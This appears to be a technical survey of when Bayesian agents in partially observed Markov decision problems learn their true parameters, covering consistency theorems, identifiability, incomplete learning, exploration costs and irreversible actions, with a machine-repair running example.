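The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Hammar and colleagues leave finite-sample bounds to future work. The posterior can concentrate much faster than the proof suggests. Suppose the machine is always faulty, the true θ is 0.7, and the prior is uniform between 0.5 and 0.9. The expected excess discrepancy under the posterior is then roughly 1/t, or about 0.01 after 100 steps. The proof's exponential bound for ε = 0.01 requires every Zₜ(θ) to be within 0.00125 of the discrepancy at θ. For θ = 0.9, the standard error of Zₜ falls to that level only after about 245,000 steps.

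The posterior also need not converge to a single point. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in the journal version of the work, *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning*, by saying that the conjectures "converge to best fits". Their fit does converge to the best available, but the conjectures themselves may not converge. In Berk's coin example, both candidates have an excess discrepancy of zero, so the theorem holds although the posterior never settles on either. The theorem also holds for the owner who always repairs and learns nothing.

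The posterior may fail to concentrate on a candidate even if its discrepancy is always strictly lower than the others'. Esponda and colleagues point out that this advantage can shrink to zero as the agent's behaviour changes. If the gap between two candidates' average discrepancies after t steps is 1/t, the expected log odds in favour of the better one, apart from the prior, stay at 1 however long the agent continues. Chance can easily outweigh an advantage this small. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the posterior concentrates on candidates whose discrepancy is close to the minimum.

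For the same reason, it does not guarantee that the agent will learn the true θ. Such a guarantee requires further conditions on the model and on which actions the agent tries.

A small discrepancy also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it measures how well a model predicts without regard to costs. Suppose an accident that costs 100,000 happens with probability 0.0001 per step, independently of the alarm, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.25. One candidate has the correct alarm probability but puts the probability of an accident at one in a million. Another has the correct accident probability but puts the probability of an alarm at 0.27. Their discrepancies are 0.00036 and 0.00103, so the posterior will concentrate on the first candidate. An agent that plans with that candidate will expect accidents to cost 0.1 per step, when they actually cost 10 on average.

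## When does the agent learn the true parameters?

Suppose the true parameter is among the candidates and the agent uses the exact likelihood, with a separate state belief for each candidate. This avoids the problem that plug-in beliefs caused. The true parameter then has zero discrepancy under every policy, so the agent will learn it unless false candidates predict equally well or the prior gives too little weight to candidates near the truth.

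### Doob's theorem

The oldest general result, proved by Joseph Doob, needs very few assumptions. If any method can find the true parameter from unlimited data, the Bayesian posterior converges to it too, except in a set of cases to which the prior gives probability zero. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) reviews this theorem and the work that followed.

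The proof treats θ as a random draw from the prior. For any set A of candidates, such as all values of θ above 0.7, the agent's current probability for A equals the average of the probabilities it could hold after the next observation, so the sequence of probabilities is a martingale. Because it stays between 0 and 1, it converges with probability one, and its limit is the probability of A given the infinite history. If that history determines θ, the limit is 1 when θ lies in A and 0 otherwise.

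This argument also works for hidden states, dependent observations and an agent that acts on its posterior. But the agent's actions affect whether the history determines θ. For example, if the owner always repairs the machine, the history never determines θ.

The exception for cases of prior probability zero doesn't matter if the candidate set is finite and every candidate has a positive prior probability. An owner who considers 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, one of which is true, will learn which one it is if the history determines it. With a continuous prior, however, every value of θ has probability zero, including the true one, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent will fail to learn it.

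An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine is always faulty and Θ runs from 0.5 to 0.9. For every θ except 0.7, the alarm sounds independently at each step with probability θ. For θ = 0.7, alarm and silence alternate. Anyone could recognise the alternation after a few dozen steps, so a good estimator exists. But a uniform prior gives 0.7 probability zero. If the true θ is 0.7, the posterior settles on 0.5, because the alarm sounds at half of the steps.

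As Shalizi recounts, Diaconis and Freedman showed that even very natural priors can lead to inconsistency. Later work, following Schwartz, therefore looked for conditions that guarantee convergence whatever the truth is. The main condition is that, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the candidates whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is below ε. The alternating alarm violates this condition because the other values near 0.7 all predict the alternation badly.

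The real machine satisfies this condition, which is easy to check even though the state is hidden. The likelihood is a sum over all possible paths of the hidden state. If a candidate makes each observation probability at most 1 per cent smaller than the truth does, then each term, and therefore the whole sum, shrinks by at most a factor of 0.99 per step. If the true θ is 0.7, all values from 0.693 to 0.703 qualify, and a uniform prior between 0.5 and 0.9 gives them a total probability of 0.025. The same comparison works for any other margin and for every history and policy.

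### State beliefs and the distant past

The prior condition ensures that good candidate parameters keep enough weight. A consistency proof must also show that bad ones lose theirs, which is harder when the states are hidden.

Under the exact likelihood, a candidate's expected loss at each step is the divergence between the true prediction, made from the correct state belief, and the candidate's prediction, made from its own belief. We can still use the martingale argument from the plug-in theorem to replace the observed log ratios with these expected losses. But each candidate's belief depends on the whole history, so losses at distant steps depend on each other, and their average may not converge. A small change in θ also changes the belief slightly at every step. If these changes accumulated, two neighbouring candidates could eventually make very different predictions, and we could no longer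 control infinitely many candidates by checking finitely many.

Both difficulties disappear if the influence of early observations on the belief fades away, which statisticians call forgetting. Suppose two owners know that θ = 0.8 and keep running the machine, but one starts with a fault belief of 0 and the other with 0.5. After three silent runs, their beliefs are 0.04 and 0.06. If all three runs set off alarms instead, their beliefs are 0.92 and 0.99. If they repair the machine, both beliefs drop to 0.

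Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) state a general result of this kind in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs about the state, the predicted observation distributions differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do, where both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability. For the machine, γ is the gap between the two alarm rates, which is 0.6 if θ = 0.8 and 0.3 if θ = 0.5.

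Suppose an agent computes its belief from only the last L steps, starting from a uniform belief. In a γ-observable POMDP, the expected error relative to the belief based on the full history is at most ε if L is large enough. The required L grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε and at most with 1/γ⁴. This result holds for any transition probabilities and every policy, including one that uses the full history. It does not hold for every history, because some unlikely sequences of observations leave the two beliefs far apart.

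The result covers only beliefs that the agent computes with the true parameters. A consistency proof also needs forgetting for false candidates, whose beliefs come from observations that those candidates did not generate. Many authors ensure this with a strong mixing condition similar to the one in Tan and Xu's theorem. The machine violates this condition, but regular repairs have the same effect.

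### Dependent data without actions

Shalizi starts from the long-run loss per step, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. The divergence rate h(θ) of a candidate θ is the expected log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the candidate, divided by the number of steps, as that number goes to infinity. His central assumption is that the observed log-likelihood ratio per step converges to h(θ) with probability one. Information theorists have proved this convergence for broad classes of processes.

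The density of the posterior at θ then shrinks roughly like exp(−t [h(θ) − h_min]), where h_min is the smallest rate that the prior supports. To get from single candidates to the whole posterior, Shalizi assumes a growing sequence of candidate sets with three properties: the prior probability outside the sets falls exponentially, the log-likelihood ratios within each set are close to their limits by the time the set is in use, and the sets contain candidates close enough to the best. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of any set of candidates whose rates all exceed h_min by a fixed margin goes to zero.

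Shalizi's example is a process with two hidden states. From state 1 it always moves to state 2, and from state 2 it stays or returns to state 1 with equal probability. The observation is 0 when the process stays in state 2 and 1 otherwise, so the ones come in blocks of even length. After a long run of ones, the next observation depends on whether the run's length so far is odd or even. A model that uses only a fixed number of past observations cannot determine this when the run is longer than that number. The candidate models all have such a finite memory, so they are all false. But models with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, and with a suitable prior the posterior moves towards them.

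The theorem therefore covers both correct specification and misspecification. It can be hard to apply, because one of the assumptions about the growing sets is awkward to check, as Shalizi himself says. Its setting also doesn't include actions. If an agent keeps changing its policy, a candidate's log-likelihood ratio per step may never converge, and then the central assumption fails.

Douc, Olsson and Roueff (2016), in *Posterior consistency for partially observed Markov models*, give more concrete conditions for hidden states. They consider a Markov process that consists of a hidden part and an observed part. Their basic theorem guarantees that the posterior converges to the true parameter with probability one if

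1. the candidate set is compact;
2. the process has a unique long-run distribution under every candidate;
3. maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true parameter;
4. every candidate allows every transition between combinations of state and observation;
5. for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the candidates whose average divergence from the truth is below δ, where one computes the divergence as if the state were visible.

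The fifth condition is convenient because divergences are much easier to calculate when the states are visible. It is sufficient because someone who sees both the states and the observations can tell two models apart at least as quickly as someone who sees only the observations. After one run of a working machine, for example, the divergence between θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5 is 0.0025 for someone who only hears the alarm and 0.019 for someone who also sees the state. Candidates with a small divergence from the truth when the states are visible must therefore also have a small divergence when only the observations are visible.

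The third condition contains everything that the previous subsection described as difficult, including forgetting and the requirement that false candidates predict differently. Douc and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior learns the truth wherever maximum likelihood does. They can therefore use the many existing results about maximum likelihood for hidden Markov models. They also extend their theorem to unbounded candidate sets, such as those economists use to model the changing volatility of share prices.

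Their setting has no actions either, but it lets the next state depend on both the last state and the last observation. It therefore includes an agent that chooses its action from the last observation by a fixed rule, such as an owner who repairs the machine after every alarm. The fourth condition fails for the machine itself, because a faulty machine never recovers on its own.

Douc and colleagues offer a second version for hidden Markov models with impossible transitions, but its condition on the prior is too strong as stated. It requires candidates for which an average divergence is arbitrarily small. This average compares the observations from a state drawn under the truth with those from a state drawn independently under the candidate, so it is positive even for the true parameter, unless every state gives the same distribution of observations. For a machine that is faulty half the time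 and has θ = 0.8, it is at least 0.19 for every candidate. In their proposition for verifying the condition, they mistakenly set the average to zero for the true parameter. If only the observation probabilities are unknown, and there are finitely many possible observations, all with positive probability, the path-by-path comparison from the discussion of Doob's theorem can replace this condition.

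### Different parameters, same observations

The agent cannot learn which of two parameter vectors is true if both give every history the same probability. Such pairs always exist when all the probabilities are unknown, because the names of the states are arbitrary. Exchanging "working" and "faulty" everywhere in the machine's model, including the starting belief, does not change the predictions. If the prior gives both versions equal probability, every posterior will too. A model with five states has 120 such versions.

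This does not harm predictions of observations, but an agent that plans must know which state is expensive. In the running example, the owner knows that a working machine has an alarm rate of 0.2 and that repairs lead to the working state, which fixes the labels. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* suggests using such identifying features in general, even approximate ones. If the agent also observes its rewards, it can estimate them for the same unlabelled states and plan without knowing the states' original names.

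A worse problem arises when two states produce the same distribution of observations. Suppose the machine can have a motor fault or a belt fault, which both set off the alarm with probability 0.8 but develop differently. One can define two new states as slightly different mixtures of these faults and adjust all the transition probabilities to match. Because both faults produce the same distribution of observations, an observation never changes their relative probabilities, so the mixtures stay the same when the agent updates its belief. The new model differs from the old one by more than a relabelling of the states, yet it gives every observation sequence the same probability, whatever the agent does.

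The same paper proves that this construction is possible whenever all transitions have positive probability and two states look alike but longer observation sequences can separate them. The data cannot distinguish the two models, which are a fixed distance apart, so every estimator has an expected error of at least half that distance in one of them, even with unlimited data.

Knowledge about the system can remove the ambiguity. If θ is the machine's only unknown parameter and its true value is 0.2, a working machine and a faulty one look alike. The owner can still learn θ, because every higher value predicts more alarms. If the fault rate is also unknown and could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, the owner will learn θ but nothing about the fault rate.

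Even if every state produces a different observation distribution, a mixture of some states can produce the same distribution as another state. The weakly revealing condition, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022 and Tang and colleagues used for their regret bound, excludes this. If the smallest singular value of the observation matrix is σ, any change in the state belief changes the predicted observation distribution by at least σ times as much, with both changes measured in Euclidean length. γ-observability expresses the same idea with a different measure of distance. The condition lets one infer that beliefs are accurate when the predictions made from them are accurate.

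### From likelihood to parameters

The theorems so far describe the limit of infinite data. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, by Zhang, Amin, Zhang and Jaillet, bounds the error of a candidate θ̂ after a finite number of steps. The bound applies to any θ̂ whose log-likelihood is close to that of the true parameter θ*, however the agent found it.

Let ℓₙ(θ) be the log-likelihood after n observations, and let pᵢ(o) and p̂ᵢ(o) be the predictions of the i-th observation under θ* and θ̂, each from its own state belief. For any fixed candidate, with probability at least 1 − δ,

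Σᵢ ( Σₒ |p̂ᵢ(o) − pᵢ(o)| )² ≤ 4 [ ℓₙ(θ*) − ℓₙ(θ̂) ] + 8 ln(1/δ)

The left side is the cumulative squared prediction error. The right side is four times the likelihood gap, plus a term that allows for chance and does not grow with n.

The inequality can be proved without using forgetting or a law of large numbers. For each step, define the overlap Cᵢ = Σₒ √(p̂ᵢ(o) pᵢ(o)), which is 1 if the predictions p̂ᵢ and pᵢ agree and smaller otherwise. Given the history, the ratio √(p̂ᵢ(oᵢ)/pᵢ(oᵢ)) / Cᵢ has an expected value of 1, so the product of these ratios over all steps also has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of −ln Cᵢ is at most ln(1/δ) plus half the likelihood gap. The inequality follows because the squared prediction error at each step is at most 8(1 − Cᵢ),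 and 1 − Cᵢ is at most −ln Cᵢ.

For a Bayesian agent, the likelihood gap is the log posterior odds minus the log prior odds. If the true θ is 0.7 and the owner gave 0.5 the same prior probability, the gap is at most ln 10 for as long as 0.5 has at least a tenth of the posterior probability of 0.7. With δ = 0.05, the cumulative error is then at most about 33. An owner who never repairs the machine adds 0.16 to this error at each step once the machine is faulty. After about 210 such steps, the posterior probability of 0.5 will therefore have fallen below a tenth of that of 0.7, with probability 95 per cent. An owner who alternates between running and repairing adds only 0.0016 per running step, so the same guarantee takes about 21,000 running steps. The bound is conservative, since the first owner's expected log odds reach ln 10 after only 28 steps.

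The paper gets from predictions to parameters by using two successive observations and the action between them. Different pairs of current belief and observation matrix can give the same prediction for a single observation. Adding the next observation gives a three-way table for each action, whose dimensions are the belief based on the past, the present observation and the next observation. Under suitable rank conditions, only one set of factors can produce such a table, up to the order of the states, whereas many can produce a two-way table. A small error in the three-way table then leads to a small error in the factors.

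The conditions concern both the system and the data:

- The true observation matrix satisfies the weakly revealing condition, with smallest singular value σ_O.
- The transition matrix of every action is invertible, with smallest singular value at least σ_T.
- The agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, by a fixed rule that gives every action a probability of at least π_min.
- Under this rule, the process eventually visits every state from every starting state and approaches a unique long-run distribution. The rarest state has a long-run share d_min.

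These conditions make the agent's beliefs vary enough. If its beliefs hardly ever changed, the agent could not tell from the data which state caused which later observation.

The machine violates the second condition because a repair takes both states to the same state, erasing the difference between them. However, the machine satisfies the paper's weaker alternative, which requires the transition matrices of all the actions, taken together, to preserve differences in both directions of time. The matrix for "run" is enough to meet this requirement.

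Under these conditions and with enough data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all candidates whose likelihood gap is at most G. After a suitable reordering of the states, the total error in the observation probabilities, and likewise in the transition probabilities of each action, is at most

C √(H/n), with H = G + 2d ln(2|O| n) + 2 ln(4/δ) + 2

|O| is the number of possible observations and d is the number of free parameters. For the machine with everything unknown, d = 7, counting the six probabilities and the starting fault belief. The constants C, one for observations and one for transitions, grow polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations and with 1/π_min, 1/d_min, 1/σ_T and 1/σ_O. Ignoring the logarithm, the agent needs four times as much data to halve the error.

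This result covers the maximum-likelihood estimate, for which G = 0. It extends to the posterior if nearly all the posterior weight lies on candidates with a small likelihood gap, which is easy to show for a uniform prior. The candidates whose probabilities are all at least 1 − 1/n times the true values have a total prior probability of n^(−d). Each term of the likelihood is a product of 2n probabilities, so the likelihood of each of these candidates is at least about e^(−2) times that of the true parameters. The candidates with a gap above G therefore have a total posterior probability of at most about e² n^d e^(−G). For the machine after 100 million steps, this bound is below 0.001 at G = 138. With δ = 0.05, √(H/n) is then 0.0021, compared with 0.0017 for maximum likelihood, so the posterior concentrates at nearly the same rate.

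The paper leaves the constants C implicit, and the amount of data that counts as "enough" is large. One part of the proof has an explicit threshold for the number of steps. With two states, two equally likely actions, σ_O = 0.69 and the rarer state taking up 9 per cent of the time, this threshold exceeds eight million, even if σ_T has its largest possible value of 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what slows learning than for deciding how long to collect data.

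The theorem's policy also differs greatly from a planning agent's. The owner in the theorem repairs the machine with some minimum probability after every silence and runs it with some minimum probability after every alarm, throughout data collection. An owner who follows the posterior uses the whole history, changes the policy as the posterior changes, and gives up actions that look bad. The paper notes that the theorem can cover policies with finite memory if the memory is added to the state, but that it does not cover arbitrary dependence on the history.

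The first inequality holds for any policy that depends only on the history, because its proof conditions on the history at every step. But the full proof stops working if the agent gradually abandons an action, because the bound for pairs of observations contains the factor 1/π_min, which then grows without limit. The argument that the beliefs vary enough also relies on a fixed policy with a stable long-run distribution.

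### More states than observations

If there are more states than possible observations, the weakly revealing condition cannot hold. Suppose the machine can be working, worn or broken, with alarm rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A worn machine then sounds the alarm as often as one that is equally likely to be working or broken. Two observations in a row can distinguish these cases. If the state does not change in between, the probability of two alarms is 0.25 for the worn machine and 0.34 for the other.

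*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* therefore replaces single observations with blocks of m observations and requires at least one sequence of actions under which the blocks distinguish all mixtures of states. In the three-state example, running the machine between the two alarms would be enough, but a repair that always restores the working state would make the mixtures indistinguishable. The agent must choose whole sequences of actions in advance, and its policy must include the informative ones with at least some minimum probability. Any two states must also differ in their single-observation distributions, to avoid ambiguity between states that look alike.

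The paper constructs POMDPs that meet these conditions, yet learning their parameters to an accuracy of about 1/|S| takes a number of observations exponential in the number of states |S|. In these problems, future observations distinguish the states well, but past observations barely do. The agent's belief therefore always contains nearly the same mixture of certain states, and the agent cannot work out how each of those states behaves on its own.

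An additional condition excludes such cases by requiring that past observations over a moderate number of steps can shift the belief noticeably in every direction. The error is then again of order √(H/n), and the required data grow only polynomially with the number of states. According to the paper, this is the first finite-sample guarantee for recovering all the parameters when states outnumber observations. The paper does not include a practical method for finding the informative action sequences, which depend on the probabilities that the agent wants to learn.

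### What the theorems cover

*Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* gives a consistency theorem for adaptive control when the state is visible. The controller chooses its inputs by feedback and has a countable set of candidate parameters. Each combination of state and input has a blind region, which is a set of candidates that the resulting data cannot tell apart. The posterior converges to the true parameters if the prior gives them positive probability and the combinations to which the controller keeps returning have no common blind region.

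The condition is stricter than necessary because it counts candidates as inseparable if their predictions are linearly dependent. For example, three candidates might give the probability of an alarm on a faulty machine as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They would form a blind region because 0.7 is the average of the other two, even though Bayes' rule can easily separate them.

The table shows where the main theorems apply. "Adaptive" means that the actions may depend on the agent's posterior.

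| Theorem | State | Actions | Truth among the candidates | Posterior settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doob | Hidden or visible | Adaptive | Yes | The truth, if the history determines it, except for a set of prior probability zero |
| Shalizi | Hidden or visible | None | Yes or no | Candidates with the smallest divergence rate |
| Douc and colleagues | Hidden | None, or a fixed rule based on the last observation | Yes | The truth |
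| *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* | Hidden | Fixed random rule based on the last observation | Yes | The truth, up to the order of the states, at a known rate |
| *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* | Visible | No effect on the data | Yes or no | Best-fitting candidates |
| *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* | Visible | Adaptive | Yes | The truth |
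| Esponda and colleagues | Outcomes visible | Adaptive | Yes or no | Best-fitting candidates |
| Hammar and colleagues, with the corrected discrepancy | Hidden, plug-in belief | Adaptive | Yes or no | Best-fitting candidates for that belief |

None of these theorems covers an agent that acts on its posterior and uses the exact likelihood when the state is hidden and the true parameter is not among the candidates. If the true parameter is among them, Doob's theorem applies, but it does not establish whether the agent's own history will determine θ.

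Such an agent still makes good predictions if it predicts each observation by averaging over its posterior. The probability that these predictions give to the whole history is the prior average of the likelihoods. This is at least μ₀(θ*), the prior probability of the true parameters θ*, times the likelihood under θ*. The expected sum over all steps of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of its predictions from the true ones is therefore at most ln(1/μ₀(θ*)). With three equally likely candidates this bound is about 1.1, however long the machine runs and whatever the owner does. But the bound covers only predictions for the actions that the agent takes, so it does not guarantee that the agent will learn θ.

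## Can the agent's own choices stop it from learning?

An agent can include the true model among its candidates, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still never learn which model is true, because it may settle on actions whose results all the candidates predict equally well. Economists call this incomplete learning. It does not contradict the theorem on consistent conjectures, because all the candidates are then consistent.

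### An owner who repairs too often

Suppose the machine's owner knows both alarm rates, 0.2 for a working machine and 0.8 for a faulty one, but not the fault rate f. The rate f is either 0.01 or 0.3, and the owner gives each value probability 1/2. Every step that leaves the machine faulty costs 1, and a repair costs 0.05. The owner hears the alarm but does not see the cost of a fault when it is incurred.

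The machine is working, and the owner looks one step ahead. Running it causes a fault with probability (0.01 + 0.3)/2, so the expected cost is 0.155. A repair costs 0.05 and leaves the machine working for certain, so the owner repairs. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.2 under both candidates, which leaves the posterior at 1/2. The owner faces the same comparison at every later step, and therefore always repairs and never learns which candidate is correct.

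| Policy | Average cost per step if f = 0.01 | Average cost per step if f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Run twice, then repair | 0.027 | 0.287 |
| Repair after each alarm, otherwise run | 0.020 | 0.248 |

If f = 0.3, the owner has found the best policy by luck. If f = 0.01, the owner pays more than twice as much as necessary and cannot discover this from further data collected under this policy.

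Incomplete learning can also be harmless. If the candidates were 0.1 and 0.3, the owner would again learn nothing, but constant repair would be the best policy under both.

### Optimal agents that stop learning

An owner who plans further ahead also counts what a discovery would save later, but this may not pay for the experiment. The first run costs 0.105 more than a repair on average. If f = 0.01, the owner can save at most 0.04 per step afterwards, because every step still costs at least 0.01. If f = 0.3, there is nothing to save. The expected discounted savings are therefore at most

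½ × 0.04 × γ/(1 − γ)

which exceeds 0.105 only if γ is above 0.84. For any smaller discount factor, the optimal plan is never to run the machine, and the owner rationally stays ignorant.

With γ = 0.999, some experimentation is worthwhile. But by the same calculation, the owner stops experimenting for good once the posterior probability of f = 0.01 falls below 0.6 per cent, if not earlier. A series of false alarms can push the probability that low even if f is 0.01. The owner then only repairs, so later data cannot correct the mistake.

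Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) established this kind of result for a seller who does not know the demand for a product and can choose from a finite set of prices. Keskin and Zeevi recount in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (2017) that the optimal discounted policy fails with positive probability to identify the best price. McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller can choose any price in an interval, and Easley and Kiefer extended the analysis to fairly general sets of actions.

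Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, work out an example close to McLennan's. The probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 for the first line and 1.33 for the second. The lines cross at p = 1, where both give a probability of 0.5, so charging that price provides no information about which line is correct. A seller who maximises expected revenue from the next customer charges exactly 1 when the second line has posterior probability 2/3.

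The seller starts from even odds. Harrison and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the second line can approach 2/3 but never cross it. If the second line is true, the posterior always converges to 2/3. If the first is true, it converges either to 2/3 or to the truth. Since the posterior is a martingale, its final value, averaged over both cases, must equal the starting value of 1/2. The chance of getting stuck at 2/3 when the first line is true is therefore 50 per cent. A stuck seller loses 6 to 8 per cent of the achievable revenue on every later customer.

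The outcome depends on the shape of the demand curves. In a second example, the seller's price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the posterior passes 0.54. The jump skips the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns the truth exponentially fast without trying to.

### When small changes of action are not enough

The machine's owner has only two actions. An agent that can adjust its action continuously will normally change it a little after every observation, but *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that these changes generally do not provide enough information in the long run.

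In one model, an agent chooses a number x and observes y = α + βx plus normally distributed noise. It doesn't know α or β and has a normal prior over both. There is no hidden state. For example, x can be a change in a firm's advertising and y its sales, with a payoff to the firm of y − x²/2. A firm that looks only one step ahead sets x equal to its estimate of β.

Suppose that α = β = 1 but the firm believes α = 1.25 and β = 0.5. It sets x = 0.5 and expects sales of 1.5, which matches the true average because its two errors cancel at that action. The best action is x = 1, which would give an average payoff of 1.5 per period, 0.125 more than the firm gets.

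To separate α from β, the firm must vary x. Let D be the gap between its next action and the average of its past actions, and let V be the precision of its slope estimate, which is one divided by the posterior variance of β. Each observation adds about D² to V. The slope estimate moves in proportion to D, and the next action moves with it, so for a large sample

D_next ≈ (1 + ε/V) D

where ε is the noise. The multiplier has an average of 1, but the average of its logarithm is negative. A quantity that alternately gains and loses 10 per cent shrinks in the same way, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With V = 4, the typical gap halves about every 20 steps. Smaller gaps provide less information, which leads to still smaller changes of action. A larger V weakens this effect, but Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps still shrink fast enough to keep V finite.

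The theorem covers every rule that is smooth near certainty and changes the action when the agent revises its slope estimate without changing its prediction for the current action. For almost all true parameters where the rule meets these conditions, the estimate converges to a wrong slope with probability one. A rule that always aims for a fixed predicted outcome keeps the same action after such a revision, and complete learning can be likely under that rule.

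Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, extend the result to agents that plan ahead and value information. For every discount factor below 1, and again for almost all parameters that meet mild conditions, an agent following the optimal policy never fully learns the slope. When the agent is nearly certain, a small experiment sacrifices little immediate reward but also has little value, so the optimal action stays too close to a smooth rule for full learning. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true slope of 1, firms that started with fairly confident estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 had median estimates of 0.53 and 1.36 after 1,000 periods.

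Any error counts as "wrong" here, and the theorem sets no minimum size for it. An agent that experiments for a long time before it stops may end up very close to the truth. The posterior variance of the slope also converges to a positive number, so the agent remains uncertain and isn't convinced of a false value.

### Estimates that confirm themselves

Control theorists found a similar failure in agents that plan with a single best estimate. Mandl showed in 1974 that maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the truth if every pair of candidates gives different transition probabilities in every state and under every action. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues' theorem for finitely many candidates needs a similar condition, and the repair action violates both conditions.

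Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, dropped Mandl's condition. Their controller observes the state and has a finite set of candidate parameters. At each step, it uses the control rule assigned to its current maximum-likelihood estimate. They proved that the estimate converges to a parameter that gives the true transition probabilities under the rule assigned to that parameter, though it may give wrong ones under other rules. Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, studied compact candidate sets, which may be infinite.

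Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that such a wrong limit is always pessimistic, as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Let J(π, θ) be the long-run average cost of policy π under θ, and J*(θ) the lowest achievable cost. If the estimate settles on θ̂, and π̂ is the optimal policy for θ̂, then

J*(θ̂) = J(π̂, θ̂) = J(π̂, θ) ≥ J*(θ)

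The middle equality holds because θ̂ and the truth θ agree under π̂. The agent can therefore get stuck only with a model that overstates the lowest achievable cost or gets it exactly right. In the machine example, an owner who wrongly assumes f = 0.3 keeps repairing forever and never discovers the error, while one who wrongly assumes f = 0.01 runs the machine and soon discovers the error from the alarms. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes this one-sided bias for linear systems with quadratic costs, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes it for model-based deep reinforcement learning.

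Kumar and Becker's remedy favours candidates with a low optimal cost. The agent adds a bonus to the log-likelihood of these candidates, with a weight that grows without limit but more slowly than time. While the machine's owner only repairs, the likelihoods of the two fault rates stay equal, so the bonus leads the owner to choose 0.01 and run the machine. If f is 0.3, the evidence from these runs soon outweighs the bonus and the owner returns to repairing, until the bonus grows enough to prompt another trial.

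Mete and colleagues prove that this method's regret grows only as log T when the state is visible. The weight they prescribe depends on the smallest positive transition probability and on the performance gap between the best and second-best policies. An agent that does not know the model would not normally know this gap.

### What exploration costs

The simplest remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action other than the one that looks best. Keskin and Zeevi trace it to Robbins, who in 1952 proposed experimenting on a fixed schedule. In other versions, the agent chooses a random action with a small probability at each step or, in control engineering, adds small random disturbances to the control signal.

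If f = 0.3, each forced run of a freshly repaired machine costs the owner 0.25 more than a repair. The alarm follows such a run with probability 0.38 if f = 0.3 and 0.206 if f = 0.01, so it takes about 58 runs to bring the expected log odds to 100 to 1. These runs cost an extra 14.5, the same as 290 repairs. An owner who keeps running the machine at a random 5 per cent of steps raises the long-run cost by a quarter. Experimenting less and less often avoids this permanent loss, as long as the total number of experiments still grows without limit.

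The experiments must also be informative. Harrison and colleagues had their seller try a fixed experimental price whenever the posterior came close to 2/3. The total loss over 2,000 customers was about four customers' ideal revenue when that price was well chosen, but up to 144 customers' ideal revenue when it was 1, where the two demand lines cross.

They prove that with well-chosen experiments, the total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive, because the best price under either demand line is informative and the seller keeps learning after the experiments end. In the machine example, if f = 0.3, the best policy provides no information about f, so the owner must either pay for experiments indefinitely or accept some chance of being wrong forever.

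For an agent that acts on a single estimate, Keskin and Zeevi propose a remedy that does not require forced experiments. The agent computes its estimate from a limited window of past data and adapts the window's length. An estimate based on fewer observations fluctuates more, which makes the agent's actions fluctuate more too.

Under posterior sampling, the owner's first draw is f = 0.01 with probability one half, and that draw leads the owner to run the machine. If f is 0.3, the extra cost per step shrinks as the posterior concentrates.

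Planning with the whole posterior does not guarantee learning, as the owner with γ below 0.84 shows. Easley and Kiefer (1989) prove in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that there is always a nearly optimal policy that learns every identifiable parameter. For example, an owner with γ = 0.8 could repair for 50 steps and then alternate between running and repairing forever. This owner will learn f, and because the extra costs come so late, discounting shrinks their expected total to less than 0.00002.

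An infinitely patient agent does not face this conflict. Kaji and colleagues show that a policy achieves the best possible long-run average exactly when its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The agent can therefore keep experimenting forever and still achieve that average, as long as its experiments become rare enough.

### Irreversible actions

These remedies assume that the agent can recover from an experiment. Suppose the machine has a switch that nobody has used. Under candidate A, using it permanently prevents faults at no cost. Under candidate B, using it destroys the machine, and every later step costs 1. The two candidates are equally likely, and the agent can tell them apart only by using the switch. The best alternative is constant repair, which costs 0.05 per step.

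With γ = 0.95, constant repair has a total discounted cost of 1, while using the switch has an expected cost of 10, so the Bayes-optimal owner never uses it. If A is true, this owner's regret grows by 0.05 per step. If B is true, an owner who uses the switch incurs regret of 0.95 per step. No policy can keep regret sublinear under both candidates, because the owner can tell them apart only by using the switch, and under B the resulting loss is permanent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same conclusion for general environments, where an agent can get stuck in traps.

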